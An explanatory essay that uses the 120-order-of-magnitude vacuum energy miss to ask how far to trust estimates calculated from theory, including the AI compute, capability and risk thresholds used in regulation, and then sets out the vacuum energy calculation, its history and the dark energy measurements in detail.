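# The vacuum energy miss and AI thresholds: how far to trust estimates calculated from theory

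## Estimates from theory, and how to measure a miss

Vacuum energy is the energy that space has when it contains no particles. Quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles and the forces between them, implies that this energy is not zero. A standard calculation puts it about 10^120 times higher than the value astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe. Scientific American's *The Cosmological Constant Is Physics' Most Embarrassing Problem* reports that some scientists call this result "the worst theoretical prediction in the history of physics".

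The miss is embarrassing partly because the theory does so well elsewhere. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and the Standard Model (the quantum field theory of the known particles) predicts the strength of that magnet. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports a blind measurement, made without reference to any earlier measurement or prediction, of 1.00115965218059 in the usual unit. Prediction and measurement agree to 1 part in 10^12. A later review, *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025), calls this the most precise comparison of theory and experiment ever made.

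People now calculate numbers about artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody can check yet, such as how much computing a machine would need to do what a brain does, at what level of ability a system becomes dangerous, and how probable a catastrophe is. Governments and companies already base rules on some of these numbers, though no theory behind them has a record like quantum field theory's for the electron. Even quantum field theory, which is right to twelve digits about one quantity, is wrong by 120 orders of magnitude about another. This raises the question of whether to believe any calculated number about AI. The answer depends a good deal on what kind of number it is and where the error entered the calculation.

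### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. An estimate 1,000 times too high or too low misses by three orders of magnitude. The miss is log10(predicted / measured), which is +3 for the high estimate, −3 for the low one and 0 for a perfect one. The electron prediction misses by less than a trillionth of an order of magnitude.

Percentages would be more familiar, but they treat overestimates and underestimates very differently. The estimate that is 1,000 times too high has an error of 99,900%, while the one that is 1,000 times too low has an error of 99.9%. For a quantity that cannot be negative, no low guess can be more than 100% off. Had the vacuum calculation come out 10^120 times too small, its percentage error would have been just under 100%. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that someone who picks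 a forecasting method by its average percentage error will systematically pick one that predicts too low. Tofallis recommends the logarithm of predicted over actual instead. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, also recommends it and bases its measures of bias and accuracy on the same ratio.

Logarithms also suit large errors because these tend to arise by multiplication. *Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025) gives the example of a quantity of 10 that is doubled or halved at random. Doubling adds 10 and halving subtracts 5, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale both steps have the same length, 0.30.

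A miss can't be measured in orders of magnitude if the true value is zero. In the 1960s most physicists believed that the cosmological constant, the term in Einstein's equations that acts like an energy of empty space, was exactly zero. If that were true, the vacuum miss would have no size on this scale. The scale also doesn't show how much a miss matters. A 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance are less than one order of magnitude apart, but hardly anybody would act the same way on both.

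### Where a number comes from

A number for something unmeasured can come from a derivation, a fit, a bound or somebody's judgement.

A derivation is a calculation of a quantity from a general theory, with nothing adjusted to fit measurements of that quantity. The estimates of the electron's magnetism and the vacuum energy are both derivations. A derivation can still depend on measurements of other quantities. The electron prediction needs a measured value for the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and in 2022 a disagreement between measurements of that constant was the obstacle to a test ten times more precise. A derivation can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the theory or an accompanying assumption may fail in the region where the calculation uses it.

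People usually want to use a curve fitted to existing data to make predictions beyond that data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a rule for dividing a computing budget between making a language model bigger and giving it more text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) review the rule's history in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Later researchers found that Kaplan's team had misjudged the exponents, partly because their models were small, and a 2022 rule replaced theirs. Within the range that Kaplan's team tested, the two rules give nearly the same efficiency. They diverge at larger scales, but extrapolating the old rule loses less than one order of magnitude in efficiency across much of the range that developers use today.

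A bound is a weaker claim, because it only says which side of a given value the true value lies on. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, needed a rate at which life arises from lifeless chemistry. They used the rate at which living bacteria divide, per volume of bacteria, as an extremely cautious upper limit. The true rate could be a hundred orders of magnitude lower and the bound would still be correct. A bound is wrong only if the true value lies on the other side of it, so it makes no sense to score a bound by its distance from the true value. Problems arise when someone uses a bound as a best guess.

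That leaves expert judgement, where a person who knows the field names a figure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list it alongside historical data and models as a way to estimate how likely a harm is. There is little historical data for general-purpose AI, so estimates must rely more on judgement. Disagreement between experts gives some idea of the error but can greatly understate it. Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million, about 11 orders of magnitude, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that a range reflecting the real uncertainty would be much wider.

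In practice, estimates can mix these sources. Those estimates of civilisations mostly come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. Astronomers have good data on star formation, but nobody has good data on how often life begins, so the calculation multiplies measured values by a guess.

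### Errors in a product

*Combining uncertainty components*, from NIST, the US national standards institute, gives the usual rule for multiplying factors with independent errors: the product's relative uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the factors' squared relative uncertainties. Five factors that are each uncertain by 5% give a product uncertain by about 11%, rather than 25%, because some factors will be too high while others are too low.

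NIST's rule is an approximation that suits small errors. Large errors are easier to handle in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is exactly the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If five factors are each too high or too low by a factor of 2, at random, each one shifts the product by 0.30 orders of magnitude. The typical total error is √5 × 0.30 = 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.7.

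("Typical" here means the root-mean-square. With errors of exactly 2 there are 32 equally likely patterns of ups and downs. In 20 of them the product is off by a factor of 2, in 10 by a factor of 8, and in the remaining 2 by a factor of 32.)

This is why an estimate from five mediocre guesses can be much more accurate than you might expect, but this relies on their errors being independent. If one mistaken belief doubles all five factors, nothing cancels and the product is 32 times too high. The full version of NIST's formula has an extra term for correlated errors. Powers also magnify errors, so a tenfold error in a factor raised to the fourth power makes the product wrong by a factor of 10,000.

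Multiplying accurate factors sometimes gives a wrong estimate. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing various improvements save in training a small language model. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain from the combined improvements was 7.9 times. Improvements overlap, and multiplying their savings overstated the joint effect by a factor of nearly three.

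Suppose that four of the five factors are off by 2, as before, and the last is a million times too high. If the other four all err low, the product is still 62,500 times too high. If they all err high, it is 16 million times too high. Even making those four factors perfect would leave the answer a million times too high. It would typically take about 400 independent errors of a factor of 2 to produce a miss that large.

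The Drake equation is close to this case. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 0.9 orders of magnitude for the rate of star formation and 8.3 for the lifetime of a civilisation. They use 200 for the fraction of planets where life begins, and call that conservative. Combining all seven uncertainties by the square-root rule gives about 200.2, though this applies the rule loosely because these are ranges, not standard errors. Perfect knowledge of the other six factors would reduce the total to 200.

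A single best guess for each factor hides all of this, and a toy example from Sandberg and colleagues shows how large the resulting error can be. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44. Drawing the nine factors at random from their ranges instead gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time, a probability more than 42 orders of magnitude higher. The average number of inhabited stars is 100 either way, but the point estimates don't account for how often several factors are low at once, which makes the whole product tiny.

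### The AI quantities, and what hangs on them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), a total rather than a rate per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10^25 is roughly a thousand such chips running at full speed for a year. Developers can calculate training compute before they start, and they budget by it because cost rises with it. Many forecasters also try to estimate it when they ask how far away advanced AI is.

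Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations to reach the same performance, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 10^26 with the old method. Companies can use effective compute to decide when to stop and run safety tests. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it because there is no agreed way to measure it.

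The multiplier is uncertain. One fit to hundreds of past models gave a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small models added up to less than 10 times. They can account for most of the difference only by extrapolating to larger scales, where some improvements help more. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An effective-compute figure therefore means little without the baseline and the scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies remeasure their gains every few months, which would keep the distortion from changes in scale small in their own figures.

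A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the current thresholds at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as a first filter, because regulators can count operations early but have no comparable count of danger. The filter can let capable models through. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now favours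 a threshold of 10^25.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give usable help to someone who wants a biological weapon, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The threshold determines whether training or release may go ahead with the protections already in place. Ability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but no one can test it until a model is at least partly trained.

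A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, expressed as a probability and a severity, so it can help decide whether an activity should go ahead. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Those British limits are only two orders of magnitude apart, so an error far smaller than the vacuum energy miss could put a plant in the wrong category. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle such decisions, and advised companies to use them mainly to help set their capability thresholds.

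## The vacuum energy calculation and where 120 orders of magnitude comes from

The vacuum energy calculation starts with the harmonic oscillator, which is anything that swings about a resting point, such as a weight on a spring. Unlike an everyday weight, a quantum one can't hang perfectly still, because the uncertainty principle stops it from having an exact position and an exact speed at once. It therefore always has some energy. The minimum, called the zero-point energy, is ħω/2, where ω is the frequency of the swing and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

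A quantum field behaves like an enormous collection of such oscillators. Rugh and Zinkernagel, in *The Quantum Vacuum and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, compare the electromagnetic field to a string with fixed ends. Like the string, a field in a box can vibrate only in certain patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency. Each mode of the field is an oscillator. Adding a photon (a particle of light) to the box raises the energy of one mode by one step, ħω. With no photons, every mode is in its lowest state and still has energy ħω/2. The vacuum energy is the sum of these lowest energies over all the modes.

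### The zero-point sum

Short waves fit into a box in many more ways than long ones. Because space has three dimensions, the number of modes below a given frequency grows as the cube of that frequency. Each mode's energy is proportional to its frequency. If you double the highest frequency in the sum, you get eight times as many modes with twice the energy on average, so the total is 16 times as large. With no highest frequency, the sum is infinite.

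The usual remedy is a cutoff, an energy above which physicists don't trust the theory and drop its contributions. For the string, the cutoff has an obvious meaning, since a string can't vibrate at wavelengths shorter than the distance between its atoms. Nobody knows what plays that part for empty space. With a cutoff M, and in units where ħ and the speed of light are both 1, one simple field whose particles have mass m contributes an energy density of

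ρ = (1/4π^2) ∫ k^2 √(k^2 + m^2) dk, from k = 0 to k = M

where k is the momentum of a mode. The k^2 counts the modes and the square root is the energy of each. If M is much larger than m, the answer is very nearly M^4/16π^2. Light has two polarisations and gives twice that.

Rugh and Zinkernagel estimate that the modes of visible light alone, a narrow band of frequencies, would give empty space an energy density of 220 ergs per cubic centimetre. That is more than ten billion times the observed value.

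For most purposes physicists ignore the sum, because particle experiments measure differences in energy, and an amount that is the same everywhere cancels out. But in Einstein's theory of gravity all energy gravitates, so the total matters too.

### Why it should act like a cosmological constant

Empty space seems to be the same for all observers moving at a steady speed relative to one another. An ordinary gas looks different to someone moving through it, because more of it hits them from the front. Burgess (2013), in *The Cosmological Constant Problem*, explains that if the vacuum has an energy density ρ, this symmetry requires its pressure to be p = −ρ.

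The constant density of vacuum energy requires a negative pressure. When a region of space doubles in volume, the density of the matter in it halves. The density of radiation falls further, because the expansion also stretches its waves. Vacuum energy keeps the same density, so the doubled region contains twice as much of it, and the negative pressure accounts for the extra energy. The cosmological constant term in Einstein's equations has exactly the same effect, and Trodden and Carroll's *TASI Lectures* calls the two equivalent.

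Whether the expansion of the universe speeds up or slows down depends on the sum ρ + 3p over everything in space. A negative sum means acceleration. Vacuum energy has p = −ρ, so it contributes ρ − 3ρ = −2ρ. A universe with a large positive vacuum energy would expand too quickly for anything to form in it.

### How 30 orders become 120

The figure of 120 orders of magnitude comes from putting the cutoff at the Planck energy, about 10^19 GeV. (One GeV is a billion electronvolts, or eV, and roughly the energy in the mass of a proton.) Above the Planck energy, physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity, which they don't have, so it is the highest energy at which they could hope the calculation holds.

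In these units a length is one over an energy, so an energy per volume is an energy to the fourth power. Burgess gives the observed density as about (3 × 10^-3 eV)^4. The Planck energy is 10^28 eV, which is 3.3 × 10^30 times 3 × 10^-3 eV, or 30.5 orders of magnitude larger. Raising that ratio to the fourth power gives 1.2 × 10^122.

The vacuum energy density depends on the fourth power of the energy scale, so a gap of about 30 orders of magnitude in energy scale becomes a gap of 122 orders in energy density. Three of the four powers come from the number of modes and one from the energy of each mode. A gap of 30 orders is still enormous, but any comparison between the vacuum miss and a miss in some other quantity needs to account for the fourth power.

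The fourth power also makes the result very sensitive to conventions, which is why the literature contains several versions of the number. Including the factor of 1/16π^2 removes about two orders of magnitude and leaves 120. Burgess includes it and still gets 10^122, because he rounds the observed scale down to 10^-3 eV, and a factor of 3 in energy is a factor of 81 in density. Many physicists prefer a "reduced" Planck energy of about 10^18 GeV, which would remove another four orders.

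The choice of cutoff matters far more. Rugh and Zinkernagel also try 100 GeV, roughly as far as experiments had tested the theory when they wrote, and get a miss of about 55 orders of magnitude. Bousso's *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) gives the miss as 60 to 120 orders, with the lower end for a cutoff of 1,000 GeV. The calculation would need a cutoff of about 0.01 eV to match the observed value. A photon of green light has over 200 times that energy, and quantum field theory describes it very well.

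### Calculating without a cutoff

Martin (2012), in *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About The Cosmological Constant Problem*, argues that the cutoff is the wrong tool wherever it is set, because it breaks Lorentz invariance, the rule that physics is the same for all steadily moving observers. Light has a higher frequency for an observer moving towards its source, so a mode just below the cutoff for one observer is above it for another, and the two disagree about which modes belong in the sum.

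With the cutoff in place, the same method gives the wrong pressure. For a massless field it gives p = +ρ/3, the pressure of radiation. Energy like that would thin out as space expands and slow the expansion, so the calculation behind the 122 orders doesn't produce a cosmological constant. Martin shows that letting the contributions fade out gradually, instead of stopping them at a sharp limit, gives the same pressure.

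Martin replaces the cutoff with dimensional regularisation, a standard method in particle physics that respects Lorentz invariance. One does the sum for a spacetime with d dimensions, treats d as if it could be any number, and lets it approach 4. Part of the answer becomes infinite as d gets there. Renormalisation, the procedure that absorbs such terms into parameters with measured values, removes that part. What remains for one simple field is

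ρ = (m^4/64π^2) ln(m^2/μ^2)

and this time the pressure is −ρ, as it should be. Here μ is an energy scale that comes in with the subtraction. There is still a fourth power, but it is now the fourth power of the particle's mass. Photons have no mass and contribute nothing, whereas with a Planck cutoff they contribute as much as any other particle with two polarisations.

Martin then adds up the contributions of the Standard Model particles. Matter particles, such as electrons and quarks, contribute with the opposite sign to the Higgs boson and the particles that carry forces. The heaviest particle, the top quark, is a matter particle and dominates the sum, so the total is negative, about −2 × 10^8 GeV^4. The observed value is positive, about 10^-47 GeV^4 in Martin's rounding. The calculated value is therefore about 2 × 10^55 times too large in size. (Martin writes "something like 54 orders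 of magnitude", a little less than the figures give.) It also has the wrong sign, which a count of orders of magnitude doesn't show.

The result depends on μ, which Martin sets at 3 × 10^-25 GeV using an argument about the light from supernovae. One could easily argue for another value, but μ appears only inside a logarithm. For the top quark, the logarithm is about 120 with Martin's choice and about 10 if μ is 1 GeV, so this huge change in μ changes the answer by one order of magnitude.

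Removing the cutoff therefore eliminates 67 of the 122 orders of magnitude, which depended on a guess about physics at the Planck energy. The remaining 55 are harder to explain away because they come from masses that experimenters have measured.

Burgess reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He calls the cutoff version "something of a straw man", because renormalised parameters should absorb the terms that depend on the cutoff, as they do in the successful calculations of electromagnetism. That leaves terms in m^4, which he calculates for single particles with a prefactor of 1/(4π)^2. The Z boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force with a mass of about 90 GeV, contributes around 10^54 times the observed density, and the electron around 10^30 times. These figures are rough. Without rounding the Z boson's mass and the observed energy scale, its contribution is closer to 10^52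 times the observed density.

The electron's miss of 30 orders of magnitude is the smallest, but it may be the most awkward. It involves only low energies and a particle that physicists understand extremely well, whose magnetism they predict to twelve digits. Bousso considers electron contributions up to just 1 MeV, a thousandth of a GeV. On their own, these would curl the universe up to a size of about a million kilometres, less than three times the distance to the Moon. General relativity works well at that size, so physicists can't blame the miss on an unknown theory of gravity at tiny distances.

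### Energy left over from the early universe

Besides its zero-point energy, a field can contribute to the vacuum energy through the value at which it settles. In the hot early universe, the Higgs field had an average value of zero. As the universe cooled, the field settled at a nonzero value that has lower energy and gives many particles their masses. Physicists call this change the electroweak phase transition.

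Martin calculates the drop in energy as m_H^2 v^2/4, where m_H is the mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, and v is the field's new value, 175 GeV in his convention. The result is 1.2 × 10^8 GeV^4, about 55 orders of magnitude above the observed density. Rugh and Zinkernagel had estimated 52 orders, but they had to guess how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself because nobody had found the particle yet.

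A theorist can add a constant that makes the vacuum energy zero either before or after the transition, but not both. If it was zero before, it would have been hugely negative afterwards, and Bousso calculates that the universe would have collapsed when it was 10^-10 seconds old. If it is nearly zero now, it must have been enormous at the start and then fallen by almost exactly that amount.

A later transition, governed by the strong force, took place when quarks bound together into particles such as protons. The theory of this force is quantum chromodynamics (QCD). Martin puts the transition's contribution to the vacuum energy at about 10^-2 GeV^4, roughly 45 orders of magnitude too large.

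The table shows how large the miss is under each assumption. Physicists disagree about whether any of the figures counts as a prediction, because all these energies would add to a constant in Einstein's equations whose value the theory does not determine.

| What the calculation includes | Miss, in orders of magnitude | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All modes up to the Planck energy, without the factor 1/16π^2 | 122 | Direct ratio of the two energy scales |
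| The same, with the factor | 120 | Direct ratio of the two energy scales |
| Modes up to 1,000 GeV | about 60 | Bousso |
| Modes of light up to 100 GeV | 55 | Rugh and Zinkernagel |
| All Standard Model particles, no cutoff | 55, with the wrong sign | Martin |
| Electroweak transition, if the energy was zero before it | 55, with the wrong sign | Martin |
| Z boson alone, no cutoff | 54 | Burgess |
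| QCD transition | 45 | Martin |
| Electron alone, no cutoff | 30 | Burgess |
| Photon alone, no cutoff | no size, because the calculated value is zero | Martin |

### How physicists came to see a problem

The idea that empty space is full of energy is older than quantum field theory. In 1916 the German chemist Walther Nernst proposed that radiation fills the vacuum even at absolute zero. Rugh and Zinkernagel report that he saw the total would be infinite and tried counting only frequencies up to about 10^20 per second. This gave 1.5 × 10^23 ergs per cubic centimetre, an amount he called "quite enormous". Nernst used the idea in a model of the water molecule and didn't apply it to the universe.

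Wolfgang Pauli applied the zero-point energy calculation to the universe in the 1920s, mostly in café conversations. He cut the sum off at the classical electron radius, worked out how strongly the energy would curve space, and concluded that the universe "could not even reach to the moon". Straumann writes in *The history of the cosmological constant problem* that he checked this as a student and got a radius of 31 km. Pauli never published the calculation. In a 1933 article he said it was more consistent to leave out the zero-point energy, since experience shows that it doesn't interact with gravity.

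Einstein added the cosmological constant to his equations in 1917 to allow a universe that neither expands nor contracts, and dropped it in 1931 after astronomers found that galaxies are moving apart. In 1934 the cosmologist Georges Lemaître pointed out that such a constant amounts to a vacuum energy with negative pressure. He didn't connect it with the zero-point energy of quantum fields, at least not in print.

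The Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich was the first to make that connection. In 1967 some astronomers wanted a cosmological constant to explain why so many quasars (very bright, distant galactic cores) seemed to have similar redshifts. Zel'dovich assumed that the zero-point energy somehow cancels and hoped that a small gravitational remainder would supply the constant, but the remainder was about eight orders of magnitude too large. The next year he calculated the zero-point energy itself, with a cutoff at the mass of the proton, and the result exceeded the observational limit by 46 orders of magnitude. He wrote that such an estimate "has nothing in common with reality".

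The electroweak theory made the problem harder to ignore in the 1970s because it implied that the vacuum energy had changed during the history of the universe. The Dutch physicist Martinus Veltman thought the resulting clash with observation "undermines the credibility of the Higgs mechanism". He took the vacuum energy miss as a reason to doubt another result of the same theory, but that result turned out to be right. Experimenters at CERN announced the discovery of a Higgs boson in 2012.

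The problem was well known by 1989, when Steven Weinberg published a review of it that many physicists still cite. In 1987 he had suggested why the vacuum energy might be so small. If it differs from one region of space to another, galaxies can form only where it isn't much larger than the density of matter, so observers should expect to find themselves in such a region. Bousso notes that observations later put the vacuum energy at about 3.2 times the density of matter.

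Those observations came in 1998, when two teams announced that distant supernovae showed the universe's expansion was speeding up. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the cosmologist Joshua Frieman had been planning a workshop on "missing energy," and only a few dozen people had signed up. After the announcement, reporters with TV cameras wanted to come.

The 1998 supernova discovery barely changed the size of the miss. Bousso points out that astronomers could already see across billions of light years long before then, which a large cosmological constant would have made impossible. This set an upper limit on the constant of about 3 × 10^-120 in Planck units, where a Planck cutoff gives an energy density of around 1. The supernova observations added a measured value to compare with the calculation.

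### Measuring the energy of empty space

Astronomers infer vacuum energy from the history of the universe's expansion rather than measuring it in a laboratory. In 1998 they used type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars whose true brightness can be estimated. Comparing that with how bright a supernova appears gives its distance. Its redshift, written z, shows how much the universe has stretched since the light left it. Light with z = 1 left when the universe was half its present size.

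For fairly small redshifts, the distance is approximately

d = (c/H0) × [z + (1 − q0) z^2/2]

where c is the speed of light and H0 is the present rate of expansion. The number q0 is positive if the expansion is slowing down and negative if it is speeding up. Supernovae in an accelerating universe are further away, and so fainter, than others with the same redshift would be in a slowing one. (Real analyses use an exact integral instead of this formula, since many of the supernovae are too distant for it.)

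Martin gives q0 = −0.67 ± 0.25 from the 1998 work. Converting this to an energy requires general relativity and a second measurement. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, shows that space is very nearly flat. This fixes the total energy density at a "critical" value that depends only on the expansion rate and the strength of gravity, and the shares of matter and vacuum energy in that total must add up to 1. According to general relativity, q0 is half the matter share minus the vacuum share. Solving the two equations gives a vacuum share of 0.78 ± 0.17, consistent with the 70% that Martin and Burgess both quote.

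Seventy per cent of the critical density equals the mass of a few hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. Burgess's (3 × 10^-3 eV)^4 and Martin's 10^-47 GeV^4 are both rounded versions of this density, and they differ by a factor of eight. That would be a serious disagreement in most of physics, but it hardly matters when the calculation misses by about 120 orders of magnitude.

The value depends on assumptions, mainly that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales and that general relativity holds across it. It also depends on vacuum energy causing the acceleration. Astronomers use the more cautious name "dark energy" for whatever causes the acceleration.

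### Is dark energy constant?

If dark energy is vacuum energy, its density never changes. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests whether the density is constant by mapping millions of galaxies. Because of sound waves in the early universe, galaxies are slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Astronomers can use this distance as a ruler, and its apparent size at different redshifts shows how fast space was expanding at different times.

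Researchers usually describe the results with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. In the common alternative, w changes over time as w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w0 is the present value of w, and wa sets how much w differed in the past.

In 2025 the DESI team combined its second data release with the microwave background and found a 3.1σ preference for a changing w. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 500 tries. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026). The 4.2σ figure fell to 3.2σ after the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated the supernovae behind it, Wang, Wang and Zhang report in *Study of dynamical dark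 energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026). In their own analysis, they used several catalogues and several formulas for w and got between 2.1σ and 3.7σ.

The Dark Energy Survey published its full six-year analysis in June 2026. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined four kinds of evidence, including DESI's, and found w0 = −0.82 and wa = −0.63, which is 3.0σ away from a cosmological constant. They call this a "weak preference". When they left out any one kind of evidence, the deviation was between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, always in the same direction.

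Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. But physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery, and more of the same data may not reach that level. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that DESI and the microwave background on their own would reach only 3.9σ, even with DESI's planned extension. It proposes using DESI to follow up new supernovae from the Rubin Observatory in Chile. For now the evidence is suggestive, but it depends on how people calibrate supernovae, which is a good reason to wait.

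The vacuum energy miss is almost the same whoever is right. With Abbott and colleagues' values, dark energy was about 9% denser than now when the universe was 71% of its present size, and within about 1% of today's density when the universe was half its present size. A 9% change is 0.04 orders of magnitude, compared with a miss of 30, 55 or 122 orders of magnitude.

If dark energy is changing over time, the miss could be even larger. Vacuum energy can't change, so at least part of the dark energy would have to be something else, perhaps a new field that is still settling. The vacuum's share might then be much smaller than the density astronomers measure, or exactly zero. Theorists would still have to explain why the electron's calculated contribution doesn't show up in the measurements.

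## Whether quantum field theory made a failed prediction

Each figure in the table above describes what quantum fields contribute to the energy of empty space. Astronomers can only measure a total:

effective constant = bare constant + vacuum contribution

The bare constant is the cosmological constant in Einstein's equations before quantum fields are taken into account. It can have any value, positive or negative. Since it has the same effect as vacuum energy, no observation can separate the two.

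In units where the observed density is 1, Martin's sum over the Standard Model particles comes to about −2 × 10^55. If the bare constant is 2 × 10^55 + 1, the total is 1, which matches observation. Quantum field theory doesn't fix the bare constant, so it doesn't fix the total either. To predict the total, a physicist has to add an assumption, for example that the bare constant is zero, or at least that it doesn't happen to cancel nearly all of the sum.

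The calculation wasn't much of a forecast in the ordinary sense, either, since Zel'dovich already knew in 1968 that observations ruled out his answer.

### The constant as a measured number

Physicists adjust bare constants in their most successful calculations, though doing so may look like cheating. Particles that briefly appear around an electron change its effective charge, and without a cutoff the calculated change is infinite. Physicists choose a bare charge that, added to this change, gives the charge they measure. They then use the measured charge to calculate other things, including the electron's magnetism. This procedure is called renormalisation, and the twelve-digit agreement depends on it. Physicists don't count the electron's charge as a failed prediction, because it is an input to the theory.

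Bianchi and Rovelli (2010), in *Why all these prejudices against a constant?*, want to treat the cosmological constant in the same way. The most general simple form of general relativity has two constants, the strength of gravity and the cosmological constant. Nobody can derive the strength of gravity from theory, and physicists don't consider that a crisis. Bianchi and Rovelli would find a cosmological constant of zero more puzzling than a nonzero one.

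They think the usual account contains a logical mistake. General relativity already had a simple explanation for the accelerating expansion. Particle physics offered another, that quantum fields cause the whole effect, and it was wrong by 120 orders of magnitude. Many physicists concluded that the simple explanation was doubtful, when the reasonable conclusion is that something is missing from the particle physics.

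This is a good defence of astronomers who use a cosmological constant, but it does much less to explain why the vacuum contribution doesn't show up. Bianchi and Rovelli admit that they know of no convincing mechanism that would keep the total small, and they count this among the open problems of particle physics.

They do offer a reason to think that vacuum energy has no gravity at all. If it did, they argue, any empty box would be enormously heavy and nobody could push it. This argument seems wrong because the same energy would fill the space outside the box, so pushing the box wouldn't carry any of it along. The inertia of a fluid also depends on ρ + p, which is zero for vacuum energy.

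Their paper also gives an example from the physicist Joseph Polchinski that makes the problem harder. Short-lived pairs of electrons and positrons change the electrical energy of an atomic nucleus by about one part in a thousand. The electrical energy makes up roughly 0.1% of the mass of aluminium and 0.3% of the mass of platinum. If the change had inertia but no weight, the two metals would fall at rates that differ by about two parts in a million. Experiments show that they fall at the same rate to within one part in 10^12. So these fluctuations do have weight inside matter, and anyone who thinks they have none in empty space has to explain the difference.

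Bianchi and Rovelli's better argument is that physicists usually calculate vacuum energy in flat spacetime, which isn't a solution of Einstein's equations if the cosmological constant isn't zero. The calculation therefore assumes a background that its own result rules out. Spacetime is very nearly flat over short distances, but they argue that the constant's effects appear only over very long distances, where this approximation fails.

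Physicists still disagree about how much this matters. *The Cosmological Constant Problem: An Accessible Introduction* (2026) calls it "questionable from the outset" to treat gravity classically and use the average energy of a quantum vacuum as its source. Bousso points out that all matter is quantum mechanical, and that using its average energy in general relativity describes its gravity accurately on large scales. A better theory would have to reproduce that success but treat the vacuum differently from matter, which nobody has convincingly managed.

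### When a calculated value counts as a prediction

The philosopher Koberinski (2021), in *Regularizing (away) vacuum energy*, denies that there is a prediction to discuss. Quantum field theory often gives infinite answers, and a physicist makes them finite with a regulator, such as a cutoff, before renormalising. Koberinski proposes that a calculated quantity can count as a candidate prediction only if it meets two conditions:

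1. It is largely the same whichever method the physicist uses to make the answer finite.
2. It is largely the same whatever value the physicist gives the regulator.

The Standard Model is probably an effective theory, one that works below some unknown energy and leaves out whatever happens above it. Its predictions are useful because the missing details hardly affect them. A result that changes a great deal with the regulator depends on physics that the theory doesn't contain.

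Vacuum energy meets both conditions poorly. With a cutoff M, the calculated energy density grows as M^4. In dimensional regularisation, where the number of dimensions is 4 − ε, the largest term before renormalisation is −m^4/(32π^2 ε), which doubles when ε is halved. For small positive ε, the two methods give opposite signs.

Koberinski compares vacuum energy to droplets. Fluid mechanics treats water as continuous and describes waves and currents very well, but it can't by itself predict how a stream breaks into drops, because that depends on the molecules. Vacuum energy may likewise be real but outside the scope of quantum field theory.

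This rules out the 120-order figure. The 55-order figure is more robust, because both methods give nearly the same expression apart from the M^4 term. Koberinski objects to calling even this a prediction, for two reasons. First, physicists measure a renormalised quantity and put it into the theory, so it can't also be an output. Second, the result is only the first in a series of approximations that include more and more interactions between particles. The next approximation adds terms of similar size, which ruin any adjustment made at the step before.

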